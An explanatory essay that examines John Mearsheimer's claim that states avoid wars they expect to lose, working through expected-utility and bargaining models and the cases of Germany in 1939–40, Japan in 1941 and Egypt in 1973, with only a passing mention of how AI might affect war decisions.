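# Do states avoid wars they expect to lose? John Mearsheimer's argument and its use in judging the risk of AI-driven war

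## What Mearsheimer claims about starting wars

Political scientists most closely associate John J. Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago with the argument that a rational state does not start a war it believes it will lose. In his first book, *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer (1983) asked why some states on the brink of a large non-nuclear war attack while others hold back. He concluded that a potential attacker's expectations about the fighting usually determine its choice, though he named exceptions. His argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI may change how leaders forecast a war, how fast they must decide, what an attack costs and whether the victim can identify the attacker.

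### Basic terms

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that the likely losses and risks outweigh the gains. Destroying the opponent's army is not deterrence, because the opponent must be able to attack and choose not to. Mueller (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, a primer for officials, describes two ways to deter an attack. A defender can make the attack look unlikely to succeed, which strategists call denial, or make the attacker's losses look too high even if it succeeds, which they call punishment. Cold War Switzerland relied largely on punishment. It could not hope to defeat a great power's army, but it could threaten to make invasion and occupation miserable for the invader.

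Conventional deterrence relies on non-nuclear forces. Scholars began using the term in the later Cold War to distinguish the subject from nuclear strategy, which had taken up nearly all their attention. Mueller points out that conventional deterrence is the ordinary kind. It operates between almost every country and the neighbours that could attack it but don't.

The initiator is the state that starts a war, but datasets define this differently. Some count the first state to attack in strength, while others count the state seeking to change the existing situation. In June 1967 Israel struck first, but Egypt had already closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, so the initiator can be Israel under the first definition and Egypt under the second. The status quo is the existing division of territory, power or other goods, which a state keeps if it does not fight. Leaders compare war with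 this alternative. As Mueller argues, war has to look worse than the alternative for a leader to avoid it, and a leader who finds the alternative unbearable may attack without much hope of doing well.

### Three ways to attack

Mearsheimer divides the decision for war into a military question and a political one. The military question is how the fighting will go and what losses the state will suffer, and the political question is how badly the state wants what war might bring. Mearsheimer (2026) went through the argument step by step in a video lecture, *Origins of the War In Ukraine*, and it has changed little since the book.

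On the military side, a state thinking about a large conventional attack looks at the strategies open to it. There are three.

An attrition strategy aims at decisive victory by wearing the enemy down. Victory comes slowly, if at all, and the attacker suffers heavy losses in one battle after another. A state that sees no other way to win decisively will normally not attack.

A blitzkrieg also aims at decisive victory, but a quick one. Mearsheimer defines it, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, as using the speed and mobility of an armoured force to beat an opponent without a series of bloody, drawn-out battles. It needs officers and soldiers who can improvise when nobody is sure what is happening. Deterrence is likely to fail when leaders believe they can carry out a blitzkrieg.

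In a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes only a piece of territory, then defends it and hopes the other side will accept the loss. This is the easiest of the three strategies to carry out, but usually a poor choice, because the victim still has an army and a reason to fight back. The war tends to become the war of attrition that the attacker wanted to avoid.

A blitzkrieg can also turn into a war of attrition, as it did after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany expected a quick win but fought a war of attrition for four years. Mearsheimer does not count this against his theory, because he argues that the decision to attack depends on the attacker's forecast, even if the forecast is wrong. On his account, the Germans would not have attacked had they foreseen what happened.

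The popular version of Mearsheimer's argument is that states avoid wars they expect to lose, but the argument implies that a state should also hold back if it expects to win only after years of slaughter. Mueller reads the book as having found something close to a necessary condition for attack. Modern states generally do not start wars with each other unless they think they can win quickly and with fairly limited losses. This condition is far from sufficient, since many states could easily beat a neighbour and never try. A defender who removes the prospect of an easy victory can therefore be fairly confident of avoiding attack, and even one who cannot remove it has a reasonable chance of peace.

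Mearsheimer argued that deterrence depends more on how an army means to use its weapons than on how many or what kind it has. He was partly replying to the view that deterrence depends mainly on the numerical balance of forces, and he also rejected the view that it fails when "offensive" weapons dominate. But he allowed for cases of extreme imbalance. In September 1939, Germany was so much stronger than Poland, in numbers and in quality, that Poland had little chance of deterring it.

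Any state weighing an attack has some political reason for it, but the strength of the reason varies. In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview that shares its title with his book, Mearsheimer (2018) said that states unhappy with the status quo search hard for ways to change it, and often look to force, because there is no higher authority to hear their complaint. When the political pressure is intense and no blitzkrieg is available, a state may settle for limited aims. His two standard examples are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

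How often this happens is less clear than Mearsheimer makes it sound. In the 2026 lecture he said that deterrence holds most of the time when the attacker can achieve only limited aims. But in the 1983 book he wrote that a limited-aims strategy is "usually not so unattractive that deterrence obtains in a crisis", which implies that deterrence usually fails in a crisis. The interviewer read this line back to him in 2018. The two statements are consistent only if most disputes never reach a crisis. That may well be true, but it makes the theory least reassuring during a crisis, when people most want reassurance.

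The political side of the theory can also fit almost any case. Many Western observers think that Vladimir Putin expected to overrun Ukraine quickly in February 2022, which would make the invasion a failed blitzkrieg. Mearsheimer calls it a limited-aims attack by a leader who saw Ukraine's path into NATO, the American-led alliance, as a threat to Russia's existence. By his count, Russia sent at most 190,000 troops, against the 1.5 million Germany used to take the western half of Poland in 1939, and Moscow was asking for talks within a day. Both readings fit the theory, because Russia either expected a quick victory or had strong enough motives to attack without expecting one. If analysts infer the strength of the motives from the attack itself, nothing could count against the theory. Testing it requires evidence about motives from before the decision.

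Mearsheimer developed this argument for one setting, in which two large armies face each other and at least one side is considering an attack. In the 2018 interview, he said the logic applies equally to democracies and dictatorships and has little to do with terrorism. He thought it could extend to a war fought only with cyberattacks, a subject he had not studied. He did not expect AI to make conventional deterrence more or less likely to work.

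### Germany and France, 1939–40

In the case that best illustrates the argument, a leader wanted the same war for eight months, during which his army changed its mind about it.

Mearsheimer argues that deterrence is likely to hold when political leaders want war but their commanders doubt that they can win it. He gives the example of Germany in 1939. Poland collapsed within weeks of the German invasion on 1 September, and Hitler wanted to attack France that autumn. His generals resisted because they were not confident of achieving their goals on the battlefield.

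The existing plan gave them reason for doubt. It sent the main attack through the Low Countries, where it would meet the best Allied forces head-on. If all went well, Germany would gain Belgium, the Netherlands and a strip of northern France, useful as a base for air and naval war against Britain, but the French army would still be able to fight. In Mearsheimer's terms, this was a limited-aims strategy that threatened to turn into attrition, and every senior German officer remembered the attrition on that front between 1914 and 1918. Hitler set a date in November, then repeatedly postponed the attack through the winter.

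In February 1940 the Germans adopted a different plan, which General Erich von Manstein had been urging on his superiors for months. The plan assumed the Allies would expect an attack through Belgium and move north to meet it. The main German armoured force would instead come through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French held lightly, cross the river Meuse and drive for the Channel coast behind the Allied armies. If it worked, Germany would win the campaign in weeks. Some generals still thought the plan reckless, but opposition among the top commanders faded. Germany attacked on 10 May, drove the British army off the beaches at Dunkirk, and signed an armistice with France on 22 June.

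Germany stopped waiting and attacked in 1940 mainly because it now had a plan that promised a short war. Troop and tank numbers do not explain the decision. *Mearsheimer's Folly* (White, 2017) gives the tank strengths of 1940 as 3,383 for Britain and France and 2,445 for Germany, with infantry divisions roughly in balance. An analyst who looked only at these numbers would have expected Germany to keep waiting.

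Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939 but hardly attacked, even while much of the German army was fighting in Poland. Mearsheimer also treats this as a decision that needs explaining. Neither ally had a quick way to win. They planned for a long war in which blockade and their larger resources would give them the advantage, and they did not want to begin it by assaulting German fortifications.

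The case does not fit Mearsheimer's argument perfectly. Bad weather caused many of the winter's postponements, and German forces trained and re-equipped in the meantime. The generals delayed Hitler more than they stopped him, and he might have ordered the weaker attack anyway if Manstein's plan had never surfaced. The episode supports the claim that poor prospects hold a state back for a while, but it cannot show that they would have held Germany back for good.

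### Would the Soviet Union have attacked?

In 1983 many Western officials feared that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could overrun West Germany in a short campaign. Mearsheimer had argued the opposite in a 1982 article that became a chapter of the book. The Pact had about two and a half times as many tanks as NATO, but by a common rule of thumb an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage at the point where it tries to break through. Terrain and towns limited where the Pact could mass its forces, and NATO would see it mobilising in time to take up defensive positions. He concluded that a Soviet offensive would bog down, and that Soviet leaders who foresaw this would not order one.

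White reviewed British defence files from the period and found much of this far too hopeful. Mearsheimer assumed that NATO would mobilise almost as soon as the Pact did. In 1977, British intelligence thought firm warning might be as short as a week, or even 48 hours, while Britain's military chiefs estimated that mobilising reserves would take 15 to 20 days. Western agencies had also missed Soviet military activity. During the war scare of 1983, part of the Soviet air force stood down for nearly a week before they noticed armed fighters on alert in East Germany.

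The ammunition figures are worse. In 1981 the chiefs told the government that the British army in Germany could fight a conventional war for no more than four days. Stocks of one anti-aircraft missile would last two days at intensive rates of use. The Pact had enough ammunition and fuel for about two months. On White's reading, the Soviets would therefore have won the long war of attrition that was supposed to deter them. White adds that Mearsheimer overlooked small, sudden land grabs and misread Soviet doctrine, which called for armoured groups to push deep into NATO's rear. In a 1983 war game at the British corps headquarters, an Afghan colonel trained at a Soviet staff academy played the Pact side. He pinned the British in front, broke through the Dutch and Belgians beside them, and surrounded both the British and the German corps.

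This is a strong criticism of Mearsheimer's picture of NATO but a weaker one of his claim about deterrence, because that claim concerns what Soviet leaders expected, and White's Western files mostly show what Western officials knew. White accepts that a force can deter without being able to fight a real war, and says that this was NATO's condition from 1967 onwards. Elsewhere White accuses Mearsheimer of treating belief and fact as the same thing, but Mueller's point that deterrence happens in the mind of the potential aggressor supports Mearsheimer here. Three days of tank shells can deter an enemy who thinks there are enough for thirty. This defence fails if Soviet intelligence knew the true figure, and finding out whether it did would take evidence from Moscow.

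White's point about attrition also doesn't fully support White's argument. Mearsheimer said that states avoid long wars even when they expect to win them, not that the Soviets would avoid a long war because they would lose it.

Tecott and Halterman (2021) defended the general method in *The Case for Campaign Analysis*. The method models a military operation and then varies the assumptions to see how much the result depends on them. They thought Mearsheimer had left out air power because he believed it would favour NATO, so including it would only have strengthened his case. They also warned that he had concluded too much from a single scenario, and White's mobilisation dates show how much one assumption can matter.

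A larger difficulty for both sides is that both alliances had nuclear weapons, which could also explain why no war came. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025) makes the standard point that leaders of nuclear-armed states avoid even conventional war with each other, for fear that it might escalate. White's own evidence strengthens this point, since an army that runs out of shells in four days has to surrender or use nuclear weapons, as Britain's chiefs said. Mearsheimer still maintains that the Soviets never considered attacking because they knew a blitzkrieg would fail, though he grants that nuclear deterrence also mattered. The long peace in Europe is consistent with his theory but is weak evidence for it.

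### Three versions of the claim

People who cite Mearsheimer on this subject may mean any of three things:

1. No state starts a war it expects to lose.
2. States rarely start wars they expect to lose.
3. Poor military prospects make a state less likely to attack.

One clear counterexample would disprove claim 1. A few counterexamples would not disprove claim 2, so testing it requires counting cases. Testing claim 3 requires comparing occasions when prospects looked good with occasions when they looked bad.

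Claim 2 can hold even if claim 3 is false. Suppose leaders seriously consider an attack on 1,000 occasions, 500 with good prospects and 500 with poor ones, and attack ten times in each group. They attack on only one in fifty of the occasions with poor prospects, so claim 2 seems to hold. But they attack just as often when prospects are good, so prospects made no difference and claim 3 is false. Because war is uncommon whatever the odds, a small number of wars started with poor prospects is weak evidence that such prospects deter leaders, unless it is compared with how often leaders also declined to attack when prospects were good.

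Mearsheimer does not hold claim 1. In the 2018 interview, he said that states sometimes go to war even when they think their chances of military success are very low, because they judge the risk worth taking for political reasons. He instead defended claim 3, that doubts about military success make deterrence likely to hold.

Mearsheimer (2025) comes closest to making both claims 2 and 3 in *War and International Politics*, a journal article on war between great powers. For claim 3, he states flatly that "the more costly conflict becomes, the less likely it is to occur". For claim 2, he again cites the attacks of 1941 and 1973 as wars that their initiators expected to be very costly and extremely risky, and he calls such cases rare.

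A war that leaders expect to be costly and risky is not always one they expect to lose, so the 2025 remark supports claim 2 only indirectly. The remark also offers two famous examples and the word "rare" rather than a count, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur or how many less famous ones a search would find. Still, the position is moderate. Bad odds usually restrain states, and desperate or deeply dissatisfied states are the most likely to ignore them.

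Even the moderate version works only under certain conditions, and a forecast of peace that rests on it needs all of them:

- **Someone decides.** "The state" is shorthand for a small group of leaders who weigh the matter and give an order. War has to begin with that order, and not with an accident or a chain of reactions that nobody chose.
- **The people deciding can judge the outcome.** Bad odds restrain only leaders who see that the odds are bad. Germany's leaders in June 1941 did not.
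- **They have a tolerable peace to compare it with.** If staying at peace looks like ruin, a probable defeat may look like the better risk.
- **They expect to bear the price.** Costs deter a leader who will have to pay them. They do much less to a leader who can pass them on to others, or who expects that the victim will never find out who attacked.

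## When it is rational to attack despite likely defeat

A state that expects to lose a war may still have reason to start it if it expects peace to be worse. Political scientists usually analyse this choice with expected utility. For each option, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. They assume that a rational state picks the option with the highest total.

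### The expected-utility rule

Suppose two states dispute a province, and one of them values it at 100 units. That state should attack if

pW + (1 − p)L − c > S

where:

- p is the state's estimate of its chance of victory, so 1 − p is its chance of defeat
- W is the value of victory
- L is the value of what it would have after a defeat
- c is the cost of fighting, whoever wins
- S is the value of staying at peace

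Suppose winning is worth 100 (W), losing is worth 0 (L), and fighting reduces the value of either outcome by 10 (c). A state with a 30 per cent chance of winning values war at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 − 10, which is 20. It should attack if peace is worth 15 to it, even though it will probably lose, but not if peace is worth 40. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 70, so a state that values peace at 75 should not attack, even though it would probably win.

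Rearranging the rule gives the chance of victory above which war pays, which is (S + c − L) / (W − L). With the numbers above:

| Value of peace | War pays if the chance of victory is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 75 | 85% |

A state that values peace at 40 or more will therefore never attack at worse than even odds, as the popular version of Mearsheimer's argument predicts. That version is wrong only about states that value peace less. Mearsheimer's own, weaker claim holds for all states. Each percentage point off a state's chance of victory lowers the value of war by one unit, however much the state values peace, so poor prospects always count against attacking.

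The rule also implies that if L − c is greater than S, a state does better by fighting and losing than by staying at peace, so its chance of victory no longer matters. This can happen when a lost war brings concessions that the state could not get by asking.

In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita turned this reasoning into a formal theory and tested it on wars since 1816. He assumed that one dominant leader decides for each state and maximises expected utility. Because he couldn't observe what past leaders thought the odds were, he estimated the chance of victory from each side's share of the two states' combined military, industrial and population strength, reducing a state's strength with distance from home. He estimated how much a leader stood to gain by comparing the two states' alliances, assuming that states with the same allies want similar things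 and have little to fight over. He also included the help that other states might give to either side. His main conclusion was that positive expected utility is necessary but not sufficient for starting a war. He also counted how often the initiators won.

The theory seemed to do well in the tests, but the critique *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (2011) disputes what they confirmed. It argues that the theory does not follow from Bueno de Mesquita's assumptions, and that the version he tested looks more like a rival theory he claimed to have discredited. Alliances are also a crude measure of how bad peace has become. Japan's alliances stayed the same between July and December 1941, even though its leaders came to see peace as far worse.

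### Japan, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in September 1940 it allied itself with Germany and Italy. In July 1941 it moved troops into the south of French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how this became a total oil embargo. Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but officials who wanted a harder line refused every licence, and he did not overrule them. Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, most of it from the United States. Its reserves would last 18 to 24 months with normal use, and less if it fought a major campaign.

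Japanese leaders did not expect to defeat the United States outright. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. The US Army historian Louis Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, gave the Emperor similar advice after the asset freeze. The fleet had oil for a year and a half of war, and Nagano doubted that it could win a sweeping victory in that time. He recommended a deal with Washington. Officials preparing for a conference with the Emperor on 6 September wrote that it would be "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States".

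They thought that peace would ruin Japan anyway. The Americans would restore trade only if Japan left China and Indochina and gave up its alliance with Germany, and the Japanese feared that the Americans would demand Manchuria next. General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, warned that Japan would be a third-class nation within two or three years if it "just sat tight". At the end of November his predecessor, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, asked why Japan could not accept broken economic relations without going to war. Tojo answered that this would gradually impoverish Japan. By September Nagano had also come to support war. He argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so had to fight.

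Waiting would also have made Japan's odds worse. In late 1941 Japan had 70 per cent of the naval tonnage of the United States. The Japanese projected that this would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, basing the American figures on ships already ordered. This is the logic of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

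Japan's political aim was a negotiated settlement. It planned to seize Malaya, the Philippines and the Indies, fortify a ring of Pacific islands around them, and make retaking each island so bloody that the Americans would let it keep much of what it had won. Yamamoto wanted the raid on Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet out of the way for about six months while Japan did this. Morton found no sign in the Japanese plans that Japan intended to invade the United States.

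With the numbers used earlier, Japan resembles a state for which peace is worth 5. Such a state should fight if its chance of winning is better than 15 per cent. Mearsheimer reads the case similarly. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, quoted in the blog post *Pearl Harbor, once more* (2014), he wrote that Japan could avoid "economic strangulation" only by abandoning China, Indochina and perhaps Manchuria.

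Peace looked this bad partly because Japan's leaders refused to give up the war in China, where 180,000 of their soldiers had already died. In October Konoye begged Tojo, then war minister, to yield temporarily over the troops there, but Tojo refused. A leader able to accept those losses and abandon the war could have chosen a tolerable peace.

Japan could also have chosen a smaller war, against the British and Dutch colonies alone. Morton thinks attacking the United States at all was perhaps Japan's major error. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, only 39 per cent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Japanese leaders discussed this option but concluded that the United States would fight anyway. They were right about Roosevelt, who privately promised the British ambassador a few days before Pearl Harbor that the United States would fight.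 They seem to have given little thought to whether Congress would have agreed.

Scholars still disagree about whether Japan's decision was rational. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, thinks it was, if rationality means a conscious calculation that serves a consistent set of values. He found "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives", not a rush to national suicide. In *Japan's Last War*, the historian Saburō Ienaga blamed an authoritarian and irrational military, in a state that controlled what its people could read and learn. The historian Akira Iriye told the broadcaster Laurence Rees that it was irrational to think Japan could fight the Americans, British, Dutch and Chinese together, even if the Pearl Harbor plan made sense as a plan for one battle.

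Sagan's argument about the choice itself is stronger, because going to war followed from what Japan's leaders believed and wanted. Their beliefs are much harder to defend. *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions* (Michaels 2022) cites the political scientist Bruce Russett's observation that they left the effect of Pearl Harbor on the American will to win "completely unanalyzed", even though their whole plan for ending the war depended on that will breaking. Record adds that the Japanese army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. It regarded war with the United States as the navy's business, and saw no reason to worry as long as the navy did not say outright that the war was hopeless.

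Michaels also cites researchers who explain the decision with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people will gamble more to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. The expected-utility rule treats losses and gains alike. If prospect theory is right, leaders who believe they are losing what they already have will accept worse odds than those in the table.

American officials had made a similar assumption, that states avoid wars they expect to lose. Dean Acheson, one of the officials who blocked the oil licences, believed that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. He was right that an attack would end in disaster, but he did not account for what the Japanese expected to happen if they stayed at peace.

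### Egypt, 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the war of June 1967 and still held everything up to the Suez Canal. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president from 1970, could not get the Sinai back by negotiation because Israel felt secure where it was, and the United States and the Soviet Union had little interest in forcing a settlement. Egypt was close to bankruptcy, and its people expected Sadat to do something about the defeat.

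Neither Sadat nor his generals thought Egypt could beat Israel in a full-scale war. According to Valens Global's *Sadat's War Strategy*, many senior commanders opposed war when Sadat proposed it in 1972. He settled on a limited attack instead. Egypt would cross the canal and hold a strip of the far bank, while Syria attacked in the north to divide Israel's forces. Heavy casualties would shake Israel's belief that it could always protect itself. Sadat had long talked of recapturing even "4 inches of Sinai territory", meaning a foothold.

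The plan allowed for Israel's far superior air force by keeping the troops who crossed the canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side. The attack began on 6 October 1973, and by the next morning 90,000 Egyptian soldiers had crossed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the missile cover and suffered heavy losses. Israeli forces then crossed the canal in the other direction and cut off one of the two Egyptian armies. By the time the fighting stopped later that month, Israel had won militarily.

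Sadat got most of what he wanted. He contacted the White House on the second day of the war because he hoped to move Egypt out of the Soviet camp and bring the Americans into the dispute, according to the Center for Israel Education's *The 1973 October War*. American mediation followed, then the Camp David accords of 1978 and a peace treaty in 1979, and by 1982 Israel had handed back the Sinai. Nabil Fahmy (2023), a former Egyptian foreign minister, argues for judging the war by whether each side ended up better or worse off and whose original objectives were met.

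Mearsheimer's two standard exceptions, Japan and Egypt, are not much alike. Japan's plan needed the United States to stop fighting, and Japan had no fallback if it did not. Sadat needed a respectable military performance for a few days, followed by a ceasefire. He had a poor chance of defeating Israel but a fair chance of getting what he was fighting for, and even a defeat might restart diplomacy. In the rule's terms, L was well above zero for Egypt, perhaps high enough to make a lost war better than no war.

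Whether Egypt "expected to lose" in 1973 therefore depends on what counts as losing. A historian who looks at armies and territory at the ceasefire will list the war as one that its initiator expected to lose and did lose, while one who looks at political results will list it as a gamble that succeeded. Anyone counting wars started against the odds has to choose between these definitions, and the choice will change the total.

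Hindsight probably makes Sadat look more farsighted than he was. His widow, Jehan Sadat, said in a 1987 interview quoted in *Who needed the October 1973 war?* that before 1973 he wanted a ceasefire, not a genuine peace, and that he needed another war "to commence negotiations as equals". Meek's *The Illusion of Defeat*, a US Army study, also questions whether Sadat deserves his reputation as a master strategist. Egypt also relied on luck, because one of its armies was surrounded and it needed the superpowers to enforce the ceasefire before Israel could defeat it.

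Israel made much the same mistake in 1973 as Acheson had in 1941. Its military intelligence held that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to neutralise Israel's air force, because without them Egypt would lose. Israeli analysts therefore explained away the Egyptian troops gathering along the Suez Canal. Egypt attacked even though the analysts were right that it could not win a full-scale war.

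### Why weaker states attack

T. V. Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994) is the main study of wars that the weaker side started. Paul examined six: Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941, China's intervention against American forces in Korea in 1950, Pakistan's attack on India in 1965, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

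He found four conditions that make such an attack more likely, though an attack doesn't require all four. First, the weaker state has a strategy for limited aims, often a quick seizure that it hopes the stronger side will not think worth reversing. Second, it has acquired offensive weapons that give it a temporary advantage. Third, it expects a great power to protect it, or at least to restrain its enemy. Fourth, its government is insecure, or more militant leaders have recently taken control of it.

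Paul's account is in some tension with Mearsheimer's low opinion of limited-aims attacks. The weaker states Paul describes were drawn to limited aims because a state that cannot destroy its enemy's army can still hope to take something and hold it. The two views are compatible if limited aims appeal mostly to states with no better option.

Paul's cases cannot show how often these conditions lead to war, because all six are wars that happened. Many weak states have had a grievance, new weapons, a powerful backer and a shaky government, and have stayed at peace. A study of how much the conditions matter would have to count those states too.

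### When the ruler has more to lose than the state

In the rule, the state is a single actor with one set of values, but its ruler may see the same war very differently. For example, a state with a 30 per cent chance of winning should stay at peace if peace is worth 40 to it and war only 20. If its ruler has a 10 per cent chance of staying in office while peace continues, and would stay in office after a war only by winning it, war raises that chance to 30 per cent. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in office will then attack, even though the country would be better off at peace.

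Sadat may have had some of this in mind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Hero of the Crossing?* describes his hold on power before October 1973 as shaky at best, and credits the canal crossing with wiping out the opposition to him. Argentina's ruling generals faced a failing economy and mass protests when they invaded the Falklands in 1982, and their regime collapsed after they lost.

George Downs and David Rocke modelled the problem in a 1994 article and called it "gambling for resurrection". In their model, citizens do not know what the leader knows about a war, so they threaten to remove any leader who loses one. This threat discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the leader will lose office by stopping and has nothing more to lose by fighting on, so the threat prolongs the war.

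Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), asked what happens to leaders after they lose a war. A democratic leader usually just loses office. A harsh dictator can often survive a modest defeat by crushing the opposition. Rulers who are repressive, but not enough to do that, risk exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. A disastrous defeat is not much worse for them, so they have the strongest reason to gamble. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders in the First World War raised their demands as their prospects got worse.

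Both of these works mainly concern wars already under way. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans studied how conflicts begin, and in 2003 they reported the surprising finding that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. Their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), which covers leaders from 1919 onwards, explains this by distinguishing two ways of losing office. Leaders who expect to lose office through an election or another regular procedure have little to gain from a conflict and much to lose. Leaders who fear a coup or a revolt are more likely to start one, because victory may keep them in power and, even without victory, a war can weaken their rivals at home, for instance by sending ambitious officers to the front.

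This is good evidence that leaders' personal risks affect decisions about war, but weaker evidence about wars they expect to lose, because Chiozza and Goemans measured who started conflicts and not what odds those leaders thought they had. Bueno de Mesquita also came to give domestic politics more weight. In *War and Reason*, he and David Lalman compared a theory in which leaders respond only to other states with one in which domestic politics also constrains them, and found that the second fitted history better.

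Domestic politics can also restrain leaders. Michaels points out that leaders who doubt they can win quickly and easily have reason to fear unrest at home if the war goes badly. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a state's leaders are likely to lose power and what happens to them afterwards.

### Mearsheimer and Rosato's test

Mearsheimer rejects expected utility as the test of a rational decision. In *How States Think* (2023), he and Sebastian Rosato argue that leaders deciding on war rarely have enough information to assign probabilities to the outcomes. Two reviews of the book, Gluck's *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023) and Insight Turkey's *How States Think*, describe what Mearsheimer and Rosato propose instead.

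Mearsheimer and Rosato call a decision rational if it meets two conditions, whatever its result. First, the leaders must rely on a credible theory of how international politics works, one with realistic assumptions, a consistent logic and evidence behind it. Second, they must reach the decision by deliberation, in which the main policymakers either agree from the beginning or debate freely before someone with final authority chooses. The decision is not rational if they lie, bully or withhold information. A rational state must also put its own survival ahead of every other goal.

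They apply the test to ten decisions that people often call irrational, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, and conclude that all ten were rational. They say the same of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They find that four other decisions fail the test, including the 2003 American invasion of Iraq and the 1961 American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

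If this is right, the popular version of Mearsheimer's argument is wrong by his own standard, because a rational state can start a war it expects to lose. He counts Japan's decision to attack as rational, even though he says its chance of military success was very low.

Many reviewers think that the test counts too many decisions as rational. Gluck complains that the case studies are too short to support their claims. The one on Vietnam, for example, reports that President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers but hardly mentions what they discussed. Gluck also doubts that the test avoids relying on probabilities, because leaders who use a theory to predict what other states will do already judge some outcomes more likely than others. The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023) points to Stalin, who took in outside views and briefings but deliberated mostly in his own head. Roberts doubts that this made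 Stalin's foreign policy less rational than that of Leonid Brezhnev, who held real discussions with his colleagues.

*Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo 2023) is an exchange in the magazine Foreign Affairs about whether leaders decide rationally. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies the psychology of leaders, had argued in a review of Mearsheimer and Rosato's book that leaders often rely on emotion and mental shortcuts. Mearsheimer and Rosato answered that people commonly cite all ten of their cases as irrational, and that the review had not challenged their reading of any of them. Yarhi-Milo saw real debate in Washington before the Iraq war, but they said that senior officials had refused to discuss what would happen after Baghdad fell and had pressed the intelligence agencies to support their views. They thought that experiments with little at stake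 reveal little about leaders who are deciding on war. They also denied that a world of rational states would be safe, writing that "rationality is no guarantee of peace".

Yarhi-Milo replied that the test cannot distinguish a real debate from a staged one. Days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin held a televised meeting at which every member of his Security Council agreed with him. Before the Iraq war, the American defence secretary and the army's chief of staff debated whether to invade and how many troops it would take. Yet Mearsheimer and Rosato call the Russian decision rational and the American one irrational. Yarhi-Milo added that debate does not reliably remove bias. In experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, groups that made foreign policy decisions were as biased as individuals.

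Mearsheimer and Rosato are right that a bad result does not prove a bad decision, and the four failures show that a state can fail their test. But informed people can apply the test to the same events and disagree, as they do over Iraq. Japan is hard to classify even by the book's own criteria. Its leaders met 56 times between April and December 1941 to discuss the questions that led to war, which looks like deliberation. But Record found that they refused to face the possibility of defeat openly, and the navy never told the army plainly how poor the chances were. Japan fails the test if that counts as withholding information. It may also fail the requirement to put survival first, since Nagano said that Japan would rather "go down fighting" than surrender without a struggle.

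## Why the side that expects to lose does not always give way

The expected-utility rule treats the value of peace as fixed, but the other side can make peace more attractive by offering concessions. If both states know who would probably win, the likely loser could give up roughly what it would lose anyway, and both would save the lives and money that fighting would take. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most explanations of war show why a state expected to do better by fighting than by accepting things as they were, but not why the two states failed to reach a settlement that both would have preferred to war.

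### Fearon's bargaining model

The state in the earlier example, A, has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so its opponent, B, has a 70 per cent chance. B also values the province at 100 units and would lose 10 in the fighting, and the winner takes the whole province.

War is worth 20 to A, as before, so A will accept any peaceful share of 20 or more. War is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to B, so B will accept any share of 60 or more, which leaves up to 40 for A. Any division that gives A between 20 and 40 is therefore better for both sides than war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

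The range is 20 units wide because the two sides' costs add up to 20. Peace leaves 100 units to divide, while war is worth only 80 to both sides combined. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, the range runs from 100p minus A's cost to 100p plus B's cost. The range exists whenever fighting costs anything, no matter how lopsided the odds are.

Whether either side has reason to threaten war depends on what A holds at the moment:

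| A's present share | Who would rather fight than keep this division | What would keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B hands over at least 10 |
| 30 | Neither | No change |
| 60 | B | A hands over at least 20 |

A state can therefore credibly threaten war even when it expects to lose. If A holds 10 units, it would lose seven such wars in ten, but war is still worth 20 units to it on average. B has good reason to believe the threat and make a concession. If A holds 30 units, the same threat is a bluff, because war would leave A 10 units worse off on average.

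Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that even a state certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A had no chance of winning, B would still give up as much as 10 units to avoid the losses it would suffer in winning. Slantchev also shows that the two sides cannot both be dissatisfied. Their values for war add up to less than the prize, so at least one already holds more than it could expect from fighting.

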